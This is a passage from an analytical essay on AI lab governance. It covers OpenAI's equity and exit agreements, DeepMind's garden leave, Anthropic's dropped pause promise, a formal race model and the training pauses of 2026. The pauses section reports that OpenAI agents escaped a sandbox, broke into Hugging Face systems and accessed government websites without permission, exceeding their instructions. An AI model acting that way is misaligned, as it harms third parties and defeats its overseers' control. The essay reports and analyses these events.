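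The 2019 structure included safeguards against the conflicts of interest that shares create. Employees and investors agreed in writing that the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their financial stake. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' or employees' interests might conflict with the mission. Altman told Musk in 2022 that the board could cancel all equity if safety required it. These rules addressed directors' financial conflicts of interest but gave the board no way to keep employees who disliked its decisions. A board that cancelled everyone's equity would probably have lost much of its staff.

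### The recapitalisation of 2025

Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* reports that investors balked at the nonprofit's control after the board dismissed Altman. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure, justifying it almost entirely by the need to raise capital. It wrote that investors putting in large sums "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". In the proposal, OpenAI mentioned talent only when citing the $10 billion estimate from 2019. By April 2025 the company's lawyers were telling the court that the restructuring would help it "better compete for capital and top talent".

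The evidence that OpenAI needed to restructure to raise capital is fairly strong. SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025) reports that $22.5 billion from the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on the restructuring. OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general in May 2025 that many potential investors had declined to invest because of the company's unusual structure. Obsolete points out that Bloomberg described one of those funding rounds as oversubscribed. Both could be true, since a round can be oversubscribed even if some investors refuse to join.

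OpenAI published no comparable evidence about staff, such as a count of people who had refused a job because of the cap on returns, and it had grown rapidly under the old structure. Meta's employees receive ordinary shares they can sell on the stock exchange, yet by SignalFire's figures Meta kept slightly fewer of its recruits than OpenAI did. These comparisons are rough, because people choose employers for many reasons, but they make it unlikely that the type of share mainly determined whether people stayed.

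When its recapitalisation took effect in October 2025, OpenAI said in *Our structure* that the change would help it "raise capital and attract and retain the talent" it needed. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), the board chair's announcement of the same day, discussed resources and the nonprofit's philanthropy but not recruitment. The recapitalisation removed the caps and gave every holder the same ordinary stock, which gains value in proportion to the company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had let the plan proceed on certain conditions.

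Some critics thought the change risked giving investors, co-founders and employees profits that should have served a charitable purpose, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI answered that its foundation would make large grants, starting with a $25 billion commitment. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter published that April, had raised a more basic objection. It argued that although OpenAI is trying to build AGI, building AGI is not its mission. If that is right, OpenAI would have to show more than that better shares would help it hire people to build AGI. It would also have to show that hiring them this way makes AGI more likely to benefit humanity, even though it gives staff a larger financial interest in how the company is run.

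### Shares and staff politics

That interest depends on what each employee holds. Some forms of pay encourage people to stay without making them care about the lab's valuation, while others make them care about the valuation without encouraging them to stay.

| What the employee holds | Reason to stay | Loses money if the lab's valuation falls |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from shares already sold | No | No |
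| Vested shares in the lab, not yet sold | No, unless leaving puts them at risk | Yes |
| Unvested shares in the lab | Yes | Yes |
| Shares in other companies, earned by staying | Yes | No |

The last row is close to Altman's 2015 plan, under which researchers would have earned a share in each batch of Y Combinator start-ups they stayed for. The plan could have kept people without giving them a reason to protect OpenAI's valuation. But Y Combinator had a limited number of shares to give, and a lab with thousands of employees would need a great deal of cash to buy them other companies' shares, whereas issuing its own costs nothing up front.

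Paying staff in the lab's own shares creates a feedback loop. The shares lose value when investors lose confidence, so employees have a financial reason to oppose a board that might frighten investors. Their opposition carries more weight when the lab depends on them more. Investors who have seen one such conflict may ask for a more predictable board before they put in more money. If they get it, the valuation may rise, and employees then have more to lose the next time a board wants to do something that could lower it.

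Parts of this sequence occurred at OpenAI. After the 2023 revolt, the company responded to investors' concerns with a plan to remove the nonprofit's control, but it dropped that part of the plan in May 2025. However, as Obsolete explains, the old operating agreement had put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation must generally balance the two. Lifting the caps on returns also strengthened the feedback, because shareholders now gain from any rise in the company's value, even beyond the point where a cap would have stopped their gains.

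Employees hold about a quarter of OpenAI's shares, according to *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*, a news report on the trial. At the $852 billion valuation given in KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, those shares are worth $213 billion. A board decision that cut the valuation by a tenth would reduce the value of the employees' shares by about $21 billion on paper. Brockman alone held a stake worth almost $30 billion when he testified in May 2026. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that he wrote in his journal in 2017, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?"

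The prospect of equity can influence people's decisions, although owning a stake does not prove that money decides how someone acts. In a September 2017 email, Sutskever and Brockman admitted that they had let the idea of a financial return "drive our decisions" in the talks with Musk. They had not pressed him about who would control the company because "we thought that our equity is good enough, so why worry?" No shares existed yet when they wrote that this had been a mistake.

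The evidence about the wider staff is more mixed. OpenAI told the attorney general in a letter that there was "zero support" for the claim that employees had backed Altman in 2023 solely because of their financial stakes. A former employee who had signed the staff letter told Obsolete that this was "a blatant lie", and recalled many conversations about what the dismissal meant for the tender offer then in progress. The same person said that many colleagues had not really trusted Altman but feared that the company would die, so even this critic did not think money was the only motive. OpenAI denied only the extreme claim that money was the sole reason, and did not address the likelier one that it was one of several.

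Equity can also have the opposite effect by making employees rich enough to leave or to speak their minds. Sutskever's large stake did not stop him from voting to dismiss Altman. Twelve former employees supported Musk's case against the restructuring, even though the change might have benefited any who still held shares. Someone who has sold $10 million of shares can afford to resign on principle, and another $4 million in unvested shares may not persuade her to stay.

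This freedom belongs mainly to people who joined early and have been able to sell. At a fast-growing lab, many employees have few vested shares because they joined recently. They would also lose the most if the valuation fell before their shares vested. A tender offer or stock market listing makes long-serving employees more independent, and may lead the lab to give them new unvested shares as a reason to stay.

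### OpenAI's exit agreements

Employees who have earned their shares can normally leave and say what they like about the company, within the limits of confidentiality. On 17 May 2024, however, Vox's Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI required departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would violate it. Those who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity, according to the passage quoted by Willison (2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left over safety, had already written publicly that he gave up his equity to remain free to speak.

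Altman apologised the next day in a statement reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He wrote that OpenAI had "never clawed back anyone's vested equity" and would not do so if people declined to sign. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and "did not know this was happening".

Vox then published some of the documents. According to one letter, departing employees had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units (OpenAI's term for its shares). Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed the letter, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. In an extract posted by mhlakhani (2024), Kwon admitted to staff that the time it took to catch the problem "is on me". Business Insider reported that Altman had signed documents in April 2023 that set up the company holding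 the equity and included broad powers over that equity. An employment lawyer in California called the threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* says the documents suggest that Altman knew about the terms. His signature shows that he could have known, but chief executives sign many papers they have not read closely. It is harder to excuse how long the terms stood, since several senior executives had signed them.

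OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released people from existing ones, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other. Altman's statement that the company never took anyone's equity may well be true, but the threat could work without being carried out, because a former employee with $3 million in vested units would have had to risk all of it to find out whether OpenAI would enforce the terms.

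The agreements did little to stop an individual from leaving, because anyone who signed and stayed quiet could keep their shares. They affected retention more indirectly, by limiting what former employees could tell their colleagues. Employees are more likely to leave after a colleague does if they hear that she left because of something that also worries them. If she can't tell them, her resignation looks like a private decision. In Hirschman's terms, OpenAI allowed exit but put departing employees' shares at risk if they exercised voice afterwards.

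### Paid leave at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind can hold its British staff to non-compete clauses that would be void in California. Former employees described the company's terms to Business Insider in 2025. According to heise's *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year*, the clauses commonly lasted six months for individual researchers, including some who worked on Gemini, and could last a year for senior researchers. The length depended partly on how important the person was to the company. Google called the terms standard market practice.

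TechSpot's *Google's DeepMind accused of paying AI staff to do nothing* explains that some of those affected spend the time on *garden leave*, employed on full pay but doing no work. They lose little money in the short run, but their careers suffer because their knowledge goes out of date and a rival may not want to wait. "Who wants to sign you for starting in a year?" one former employee asked in TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules*. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, drew attention to the terms by writing publicly about staff who had come to him in despair. Microsoft would have liked to hire some of them, but the accounts from former staff broadly support his complaint.

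A restriction of this kind makes a rival's offer less attractive, which may keep some people from resigning. When someone resigns anyway, it only delays the rival's gain. DeepMind loses a researcher's work as soon as the leave starts and pays the salary until it ends. The terms therefore address the second premise of the retention argument, that leavers strengthen a rival, more than the third, that the lab cannot replace them.

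They would also make a threat like that of November 2023 harder to carry out. If every OpenAI employee had been subject to a year of garden leave, Microsoft could not have put the team to work until late 2024, so it would have had less reason to offer everyone a job. OpenAI's board would still have faced a ruinous walkout, because the company would have had to pay more than 700 people to stay at home. Managers who want protection from staff revolts may see garden leave as an advantage, but it would weaken a threat made to demand more safety as much as one made to protect share prices.

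### What boards, regulators and the public do not hear

A lab has good reason to stop former employees from revealing how it trains its models, and a confidentiality agreement can do that. A promise not to criticise the lab goes much further, because it can cover opinions based entirely on public facts.

Directors depend on the chief executive and other managers for most of what they know about a company, so they lose a useful source when former employees keep quiet. Former employees no longer have a job to lose and may speak more frankly about how the chief executive behaves. Under OpenAI's agreements, they would have risked their shares if an unflattering conversation with a director became known. In 2023 OpenAI's directors relied heavily on Sutskever's memo. There is no public evidence that the exit agreements kept anyone else from talking to the directors, but if the agreements had any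 effect, it was to make it harder for the directors to check what they had heard.

Agreements that penalize former staff for criticizing a lab also make it harder for regulators and the public to interpret silence. Suppose twenty researchers leave a lab, eight of them because they think it neglects safety. Perhaps six would say so publicly without such an agreement, but only one if speaking put their savings at risk. An outsider who hears one complaint from twenty leavers may reasonably conclude that this person had a private grievance. Someone who knew about the agreement would not be much reassured by the silence of the other nineteen, but OpenAI's terms forbade people to mention the agreement. Whistleblower laws protect some reports to the authorities whatever a contract says, but they help only people who know about them and are willing to rely on them.

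Research on industrial disasters suggests that such losses of information can be dangerous. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that people often knew about the hazards beforehand and that their organisations failed to act. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, some people at NASA and its contractors knew that a seal could fail in the cold. Boeing did not tell pilots about important features of a new system on its 737 MAX 8, which then suffered fatal accidents. These disasters show the value of warnings rather than the harm done by any particular contract, since exit agreements did not cause them. But Kroll and colleagues recommend that organisations reward habitual critics, whom they call "curmudgeons", and an agreement that makes criticism cost millions of dollars discourages such critics.

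Garden leave delays departing staff from speaking out but does not silence them permanently. A researcher who resigns because she thinks a model is unsafe remains an employee during her leave and still owes the company an employee's duties. If she waits a year before speaking, the lab may already have released that model and replaced it.

Even without these clauses, former employees who still hold shares have a financial reason to stay silent, because they lose money if their criticism frightens investors. They can avoid the loss by selling before they speak, which is easier at Anthropic, now that it is publicly listed, than at OpenAI.

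## Competition as a reason to relax safety commitments

A *safety commitment* is a lab's published promise to test, withhold, secure or pause AI systems under stated conditions. In September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, arguing that a company that pauses alone leaves AI development to less careful rivals.

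Labs apply the competitive-pressure argument to their own promises when they argue that a lab that binds itself alone will fall behind its competitors, and that the world will be no safer as a result. Falling behind would by itself be an ordinary business setback, which a company with a public mission could choose to accept. The claim about the world's safety lets a lab present withdrawing a promise as the responsible choice.

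### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman set out the best-known formal version of this worry in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several labs race to build the first transformative AI, and whoever finishes first wins everything. Each lab has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a lab down, so the lab with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster that is equally bad for every lab.

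A lab values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A lab with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.9 and its only rival 0.6, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the rival can overtake it by choosing a level just below *s* − 0.3. Overtaking is then worth almost *s* − 0.3 to the rival, while letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × *s*. The rival gains by overtaking whenever *s* is above 0.6, so the leader chooses 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%. In general, the leader's safety level is its capability lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

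| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0% |

Armstrong and colleagues found that a race is more dangerous when it is closer or the labs are more hostile to one another. To their surprise, they also found that the danger grows when labs know more about one another's capabilities.

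Now suppose the leader in the first row publicly binds itself to full safety. Its score drops to −0.1, so the rival will win. Until then the rival had been running at a safety level of 0.3, just low enough to keep the leader under pressure. If it carries on at that level, the chance of disaster rises from 40% to 70%, and the leader's sacrifice has made the world more dangerous. But the rival no longer has to hurry so much. It can raise its safety level to almost 0.7 and still win, and it has a good reason to do so, because a disaster would hurt it too. The chance of disaster is then about 30%, which is lower than if the leader had promised nothing. (In the original model the labs choose simultaneously. A public promise by one of them is an addition, but the payoffs are the same.)

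A third lab can force the rival to be less careful. If a lab with a capability of 0.55 is close behind the rival, the gap between them is only 0.05. The winner can then maintain a safety level of just 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90%. The model therefore supports the competitive-pressure argument in a crowded field, but it can support the opposite conclusion when a single rival notices the restraint and responds to it.

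Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are close together, so the crowded case is more realistic. But the race model has only one finish line, while real labs release one AI system after another and can recover a few lost weeks later. The model therefore probably overstates how much a short delay hurts a lab.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy matched sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels, to how dangerous its models might become. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's requirement that the company "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its scaling "outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment. The promise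 had exceptions, and in the October 2024 version Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the more demanding industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix sets out the commitments it still makes, which depend on its competitors. The policy defines a "highly capable" model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

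| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed those competitors' safety, and to delay until it can |
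| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The first row fits the race model, in which a lab with a large enough lead can take full safety precautions. No row covers a close race against careless competitors, the situation Anthropic fears most. In that case Anthropic may delay, but it has not promised to. It also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

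Anthropic's main reason is that overall risk depends on what every developer does. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this has not happened yet.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in a post the same day. Its danger thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. For example, its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer show that the risk is low, but passing does not prove that the risk is high. Governments had done less than it hoped. Some of the safeguards for more dangerous models might also be impossible for one company to build alone. The think tank RAND had described the strongest standard for protecting a model's weights (the numbers that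 make up a trained model) as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have made the higher levels easy to comply with, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

A lab with no rivals would still face some of these problems, but it could wait until the tests improved or the security existed. A lab with rivals loses ground while it waits, so Anthropic's case still depends mostly on how much ground a lab would lose. Anthropic also emphasised rivals in its public comments at the time. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

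The new policy puts a check on this reasoning. If a major part of Anthropic's case for releasing a model is that it adds little to the risks other companies already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the company's risk report. Normally, only the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy need to approve it. Anthropic must also explain in the report how comparisons with competitors affected its assessment.

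Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by 26 May but had not restored the promise. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, and it kept the appendix on competitors. A later revision let the trust request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI had reserved a similar freedom in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that the risks in the world have changed, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

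OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September 2026. Its *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model was the first to reach the framework's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability and would need stronger safeguards. The announcement does not show whether every clause of the framework had stayed the same.

OpenAI's 2025 clause is narrower than Anthropic's revision. It applies only after a rival has acted, and OpenAI has to announce its response. Anthropic gave up its general promise before any rival had created the situation Anthropic feared. But OpenAI's last condition, that it remain more protective than the rival, guarantees little if the rival is careless. If several labs adopted the same rule, the least careful one would in effect set the minimum for all of them.

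Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, raise the same concern. They scored the safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, which the researchers warn could let them all weaken their standards over time. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, but that was before it dropped its promise to pause. The scores rate written policies, so they don't measure how companies behave under pressure. Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, tries to assess that behavior at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, and concludes that competition can leave ethics reviews in place while reducing their influence. However, the study relies on public documents, which are weak evidence of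 why a company made a decision.

The public case for weaker commitments is about rivals gaining ground, though executives may worry privately about losing researchers during a pause. Anthropic does not argue in its new policy, or in the post explaining it, that staff would leave if it paused. OpenAI's clause is about what rivals release, not whom they might hire. The 1,386 employees of AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) likewise blamed competitive pressure for keeping any one company from slowing down alone.

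### The pauses and delays of 2026

In the months after Anthropic withdrew its promise, both companies slowed down anyway.

| When | What the lab held back | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks | Its agents had attacked another company's systems, and Astra might be dangerously good at hacking |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | Its agents had exceeded their instructions and gained access they should not have had |
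| Late September | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not meet its safety standard |
| November to January | Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks | It wanted better security and alignment first |

Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the August pause came after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the pause to this incident, in which the company's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to early evidence about Astra's hacking ability.

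The September pause was OpenAI's second in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. OpenAI had disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without permission. It said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The pause lasted eleven days, based on the dates in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

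OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra during this second pause. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Reuters reported that the release had been due in October.

The pauses seem to have done OpenAI only modest harm. It had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, less than a month after the first pause began. In mid-November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked second overall, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI might have ranked first without the pauses, but it remained competitive. It was also short of computing power at the time. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that it had stopped accepting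 new subscribers to its $200 plan to keep capacity for existing ones. If OpenAI could use some of the idle training machines to serve customers, the September pause would have harmed it less than a pause usually would.

OpenAI acted after things had gone wrong, whereas Anthropic described its own six-week delay, announced by Dario Amodei on 30 November, as a precaution not prompted by any incident. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the main purpose was to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later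 models more capable.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much time these measures would gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives these median results:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Starting one pretraining run six weeks late | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities arrive |
| Waiting 14 days after each new model throughout the period of rapid AI progress | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
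| Waiting 60 to 90 days, as Amodei proposes for a future law | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months |

The first figure is so low because the wait applies only to the large training run, while the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, but it used the same group's model, so the result is not independent confirmation.

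Amodei and Lifland could both be right, since starting six weeks late may matter a lot for sales and hardly at all for when dangerous AI arrives. If the estimate is roughly correct, the delay did very little to help Anthropic's rivals in research or to postpone dangerous AI, so its value depends on what Anthropic does in those six weeks to protect the weights and align the model.

Parekh, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. The rise may have had other causes, or investors may have agreed that the delay would cost little.

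Outsiders cannot easily check how much Anthropic really gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. Anthropic has also begun giving outside evaluators access similar to that of its employees, which may let the evaluators check whether this happened.

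These episodes weaken the competitive-pressure argument against a delay of a few weeks. They are much weaker evidence about a pause of six months or a year, which could use up a lab's whole lead. Each lab's restraint was also less unilateral than it looked. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down within about four months of each other, so whatever one lost to the other was partly temporary.

### Anthropic and its critics

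On 18 November, twelve days before Amodei announced the delay, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the company's withdrawal of its promise to pause. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The complaint was widely shared, but many signatories presumably disagreed about what Anthropic should do instead.

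Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the subject closely believe Anthropic broke its commitments with the February revision, and that some have concluded such promises from any lab are worthless. The delay in November does not fully answer this criticism. A lab that slows down when it chooses may make its own models safer, but rivals cannot plan around restraint that might end at any time. In the race model, the leader's restraint makes the rival safer only if the rival believes the restraint will last.

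Others object to the strategy behind the policy. Amodei calls it a "race to the top", in which a successful lab shows careful practices are possible and so pushes competitors to copy them. He says this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which pushes others to do the same. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a lab can set an example from second place. This is a strong reply because a company that could do most of the good from slightly behind has less reason to resist losing some ground.

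There is also disagreement about how much to slow down. Amodei wrote in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock estimate that even the 60-day wait he has since proposed would gain about four months. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says that Amodei is offering to slow down to 85. Lifland would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China.

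Anthropic argues that stopping would not remove the danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that safe development is possible. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was not possible. He also says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

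Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, defended this position with illustrative numbers. He supposed that AI turns out well 80% of the time if Anthropic builds it quickly, but only 60% if a rival does. If Anthropic stops, he argued, the rival builds it and the odds of a good outcome fall.

The same numbers can support slowing down, however. Suppose that taking more care would raise Anthropic's own figure from 80% to 90%. If *q* is its chance of finishing first at full speed and *p* its chance at the slower pace, the odds of a good outcome are:

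Full speed: 0.8*q* + 0.6(1 − *q*) = 0.6 + 0.2*q*

Slower pace: 0.9*p* + 0.6(1 − *p*) = 0.6 + 0.3*p*

On these assumptions, slowing down makes a good outcome more likely as long as *p* is more than two-thirds of *q*, so Anthropic could give up almost a third of its chance of finishing first. It could give up more if its example made rivals more careful, and less if the extra care achieved less. The calculation also assumes that Anthropic is the safer builder, which those who signed the November statement have reason to doubt.

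Amodei prefers a law that applies to every leading lab. He argues that coordinated pacing would let developers take time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage, though he notes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also calls for collective action among labs combined with government intervention. A law that bound both Anthropic and OpenAI would remove much of the reason each has given for not binding itself, but only if it also covered their other close competitors.

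## Safety commitments as a reason for staff to stay

A lab that slows down for safety may lose ground to its rivals, but it may also find it easier to keep researchers who worry about what they are building. Some employees and at least one investor have therefore reversed the retention argument, saying that weak safety drives researchers away and that a lab must strengthen its oversight to keep them.

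This reversal makes premise 4, about the mission, much easier to defend. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors had to weigh the damage of a walkout against the good they hoped to do by dismissing Altman. A board that tightens safety testing to keep its researchers faces no such conflict, unless the extra testing causes a delay that lets a careless rival pull ahead. It is less certain that enough researchers would leave over safety, or that a lab would struggle to replace them.

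### What researchers will give up

Economists use the term *compensating wage differential* for the extra pay that makes up for one job being less pleasant, more dangerous or less worthwhile than another. Suppose a researcher would be equally happy earning $900,000 a year at a lab she considers careful or $1 million at one she considers careless. The differential is $100,000, and if the careful lab drops its precautions, it must raise her pay by that much or risk losing her. If 200 of its researchers feel the same way, keeping them after dropping the precautions would cost the lab $20 million a year.

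A company that spends billions on computing could easily afford $20 million in extra pay if safety precautions were delaying a valuable product. The need to pay staff more therefore protects a safety commitment only when the company would gain less from breaking it than the raises would cost. Researchers who would not work at a careless lab for any salary are a bigger obstacle.

The economist Scott Stern measured a differential of this kind among biologists in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004). He surveyed biologists finishing their postdoctoral training and compared the job offers each had received. Offers from employers who let their scientists publish came with salaries roughly a fifth to a quarter lower. The trade-off did not appear when he compared offers made to different people, because the best scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom.

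A quarter of an AI researcher's pay would be a very large sum. But publishing helps a scientist's career, so the biologists were partly investing in their own careers, whereas a lab's promise to test its models carefully doesn't help a researcher get their next job.

Vanessa Burbano's experiments test more directly whether people will work for less because an employer behaves well. In *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (2016), she acted as an employer on two online marketplaces for short jobs, Elance and Amazon's Mechanical Turk. She told a random selection of prospective workers about the employer's socially responsible activities and compared the pay they asked for with what uninformed workers asked for. In one experiment the informed workers asked for about 44% less, and the best performers tended to give up the most pay.

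A person choosing a brief online task has much less at stake than a researcher choosing an employer for several years, so nobody should expect a pay discount that large at an AI lab. But the workers in Burbano's study asked for less pay after reading a message they had little way to check, so an employer can get some of the benefit of being responsible just by describing itself that way.

Employers of AI specialists already compete on more than salary. *Pay and Beyond* (2025), a study of job advertisements, found that vacancies for AI work were more likely than comparable ones to mention parental leave, remote work and an inclusive culture. Advertisements only show what employers think will attract people, and unlike safety commitments, none of these benefits restricts what the employer may build. No comparable study has estimated how much pay staff would give up to work at a lab with safety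 commitments. Anthropic employees who turned down Meta's offers in 2025 may have given up pay for this reason, but they also owned shares that were rising quickly in value.

### Leaving OpenAI over safety

Dario Amodei and other researchers left OpenAI to form Anthropic in 2021. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) notes that Anthropic has presented itself ever since as the more responsible of the leading labs. OpenAI coped well at first and released ChatGPT in 2022, but the departures created the company whose models now rank ahead of OpenAI's.

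Anthropic's founders also gave the colleagues they left behind another option. Before 2021, an OpenAI researcher who thought the company careless could move to Google, join a university or leave the field. After that, they could also join Anthropic, which offered similar work and promised to be more careful. Jan Leike did so in 2024, after resigning as co-leader of OpenAI's research on controlling advanced AI.

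Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). The resignations clearly prompted OpenAI's leaders to give public reassurances, but these were an easy response to a complaint about computing power. OpenAI did not rebuild the work around the people who remained. About half of its long-term safety researchers left, and by the end of the year it had also dissolved Rosie Campbell's team.

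Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that he suspected many of those leaving OpenAI shared his view that the company was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. He described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who wanted to publish research about the risks, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff were gaining influence. His worries began before November 2023, but the removal of three directors who focused on AGI safety confirmed them. If others felt as he did, the employees who threatened to leave unless Altman returned helped drive out colleagues who cared about oversight. A board that considers only the staff threatening to leave can overlook others who will leave quietly later if it gives in.

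### The promise of nonprofit control

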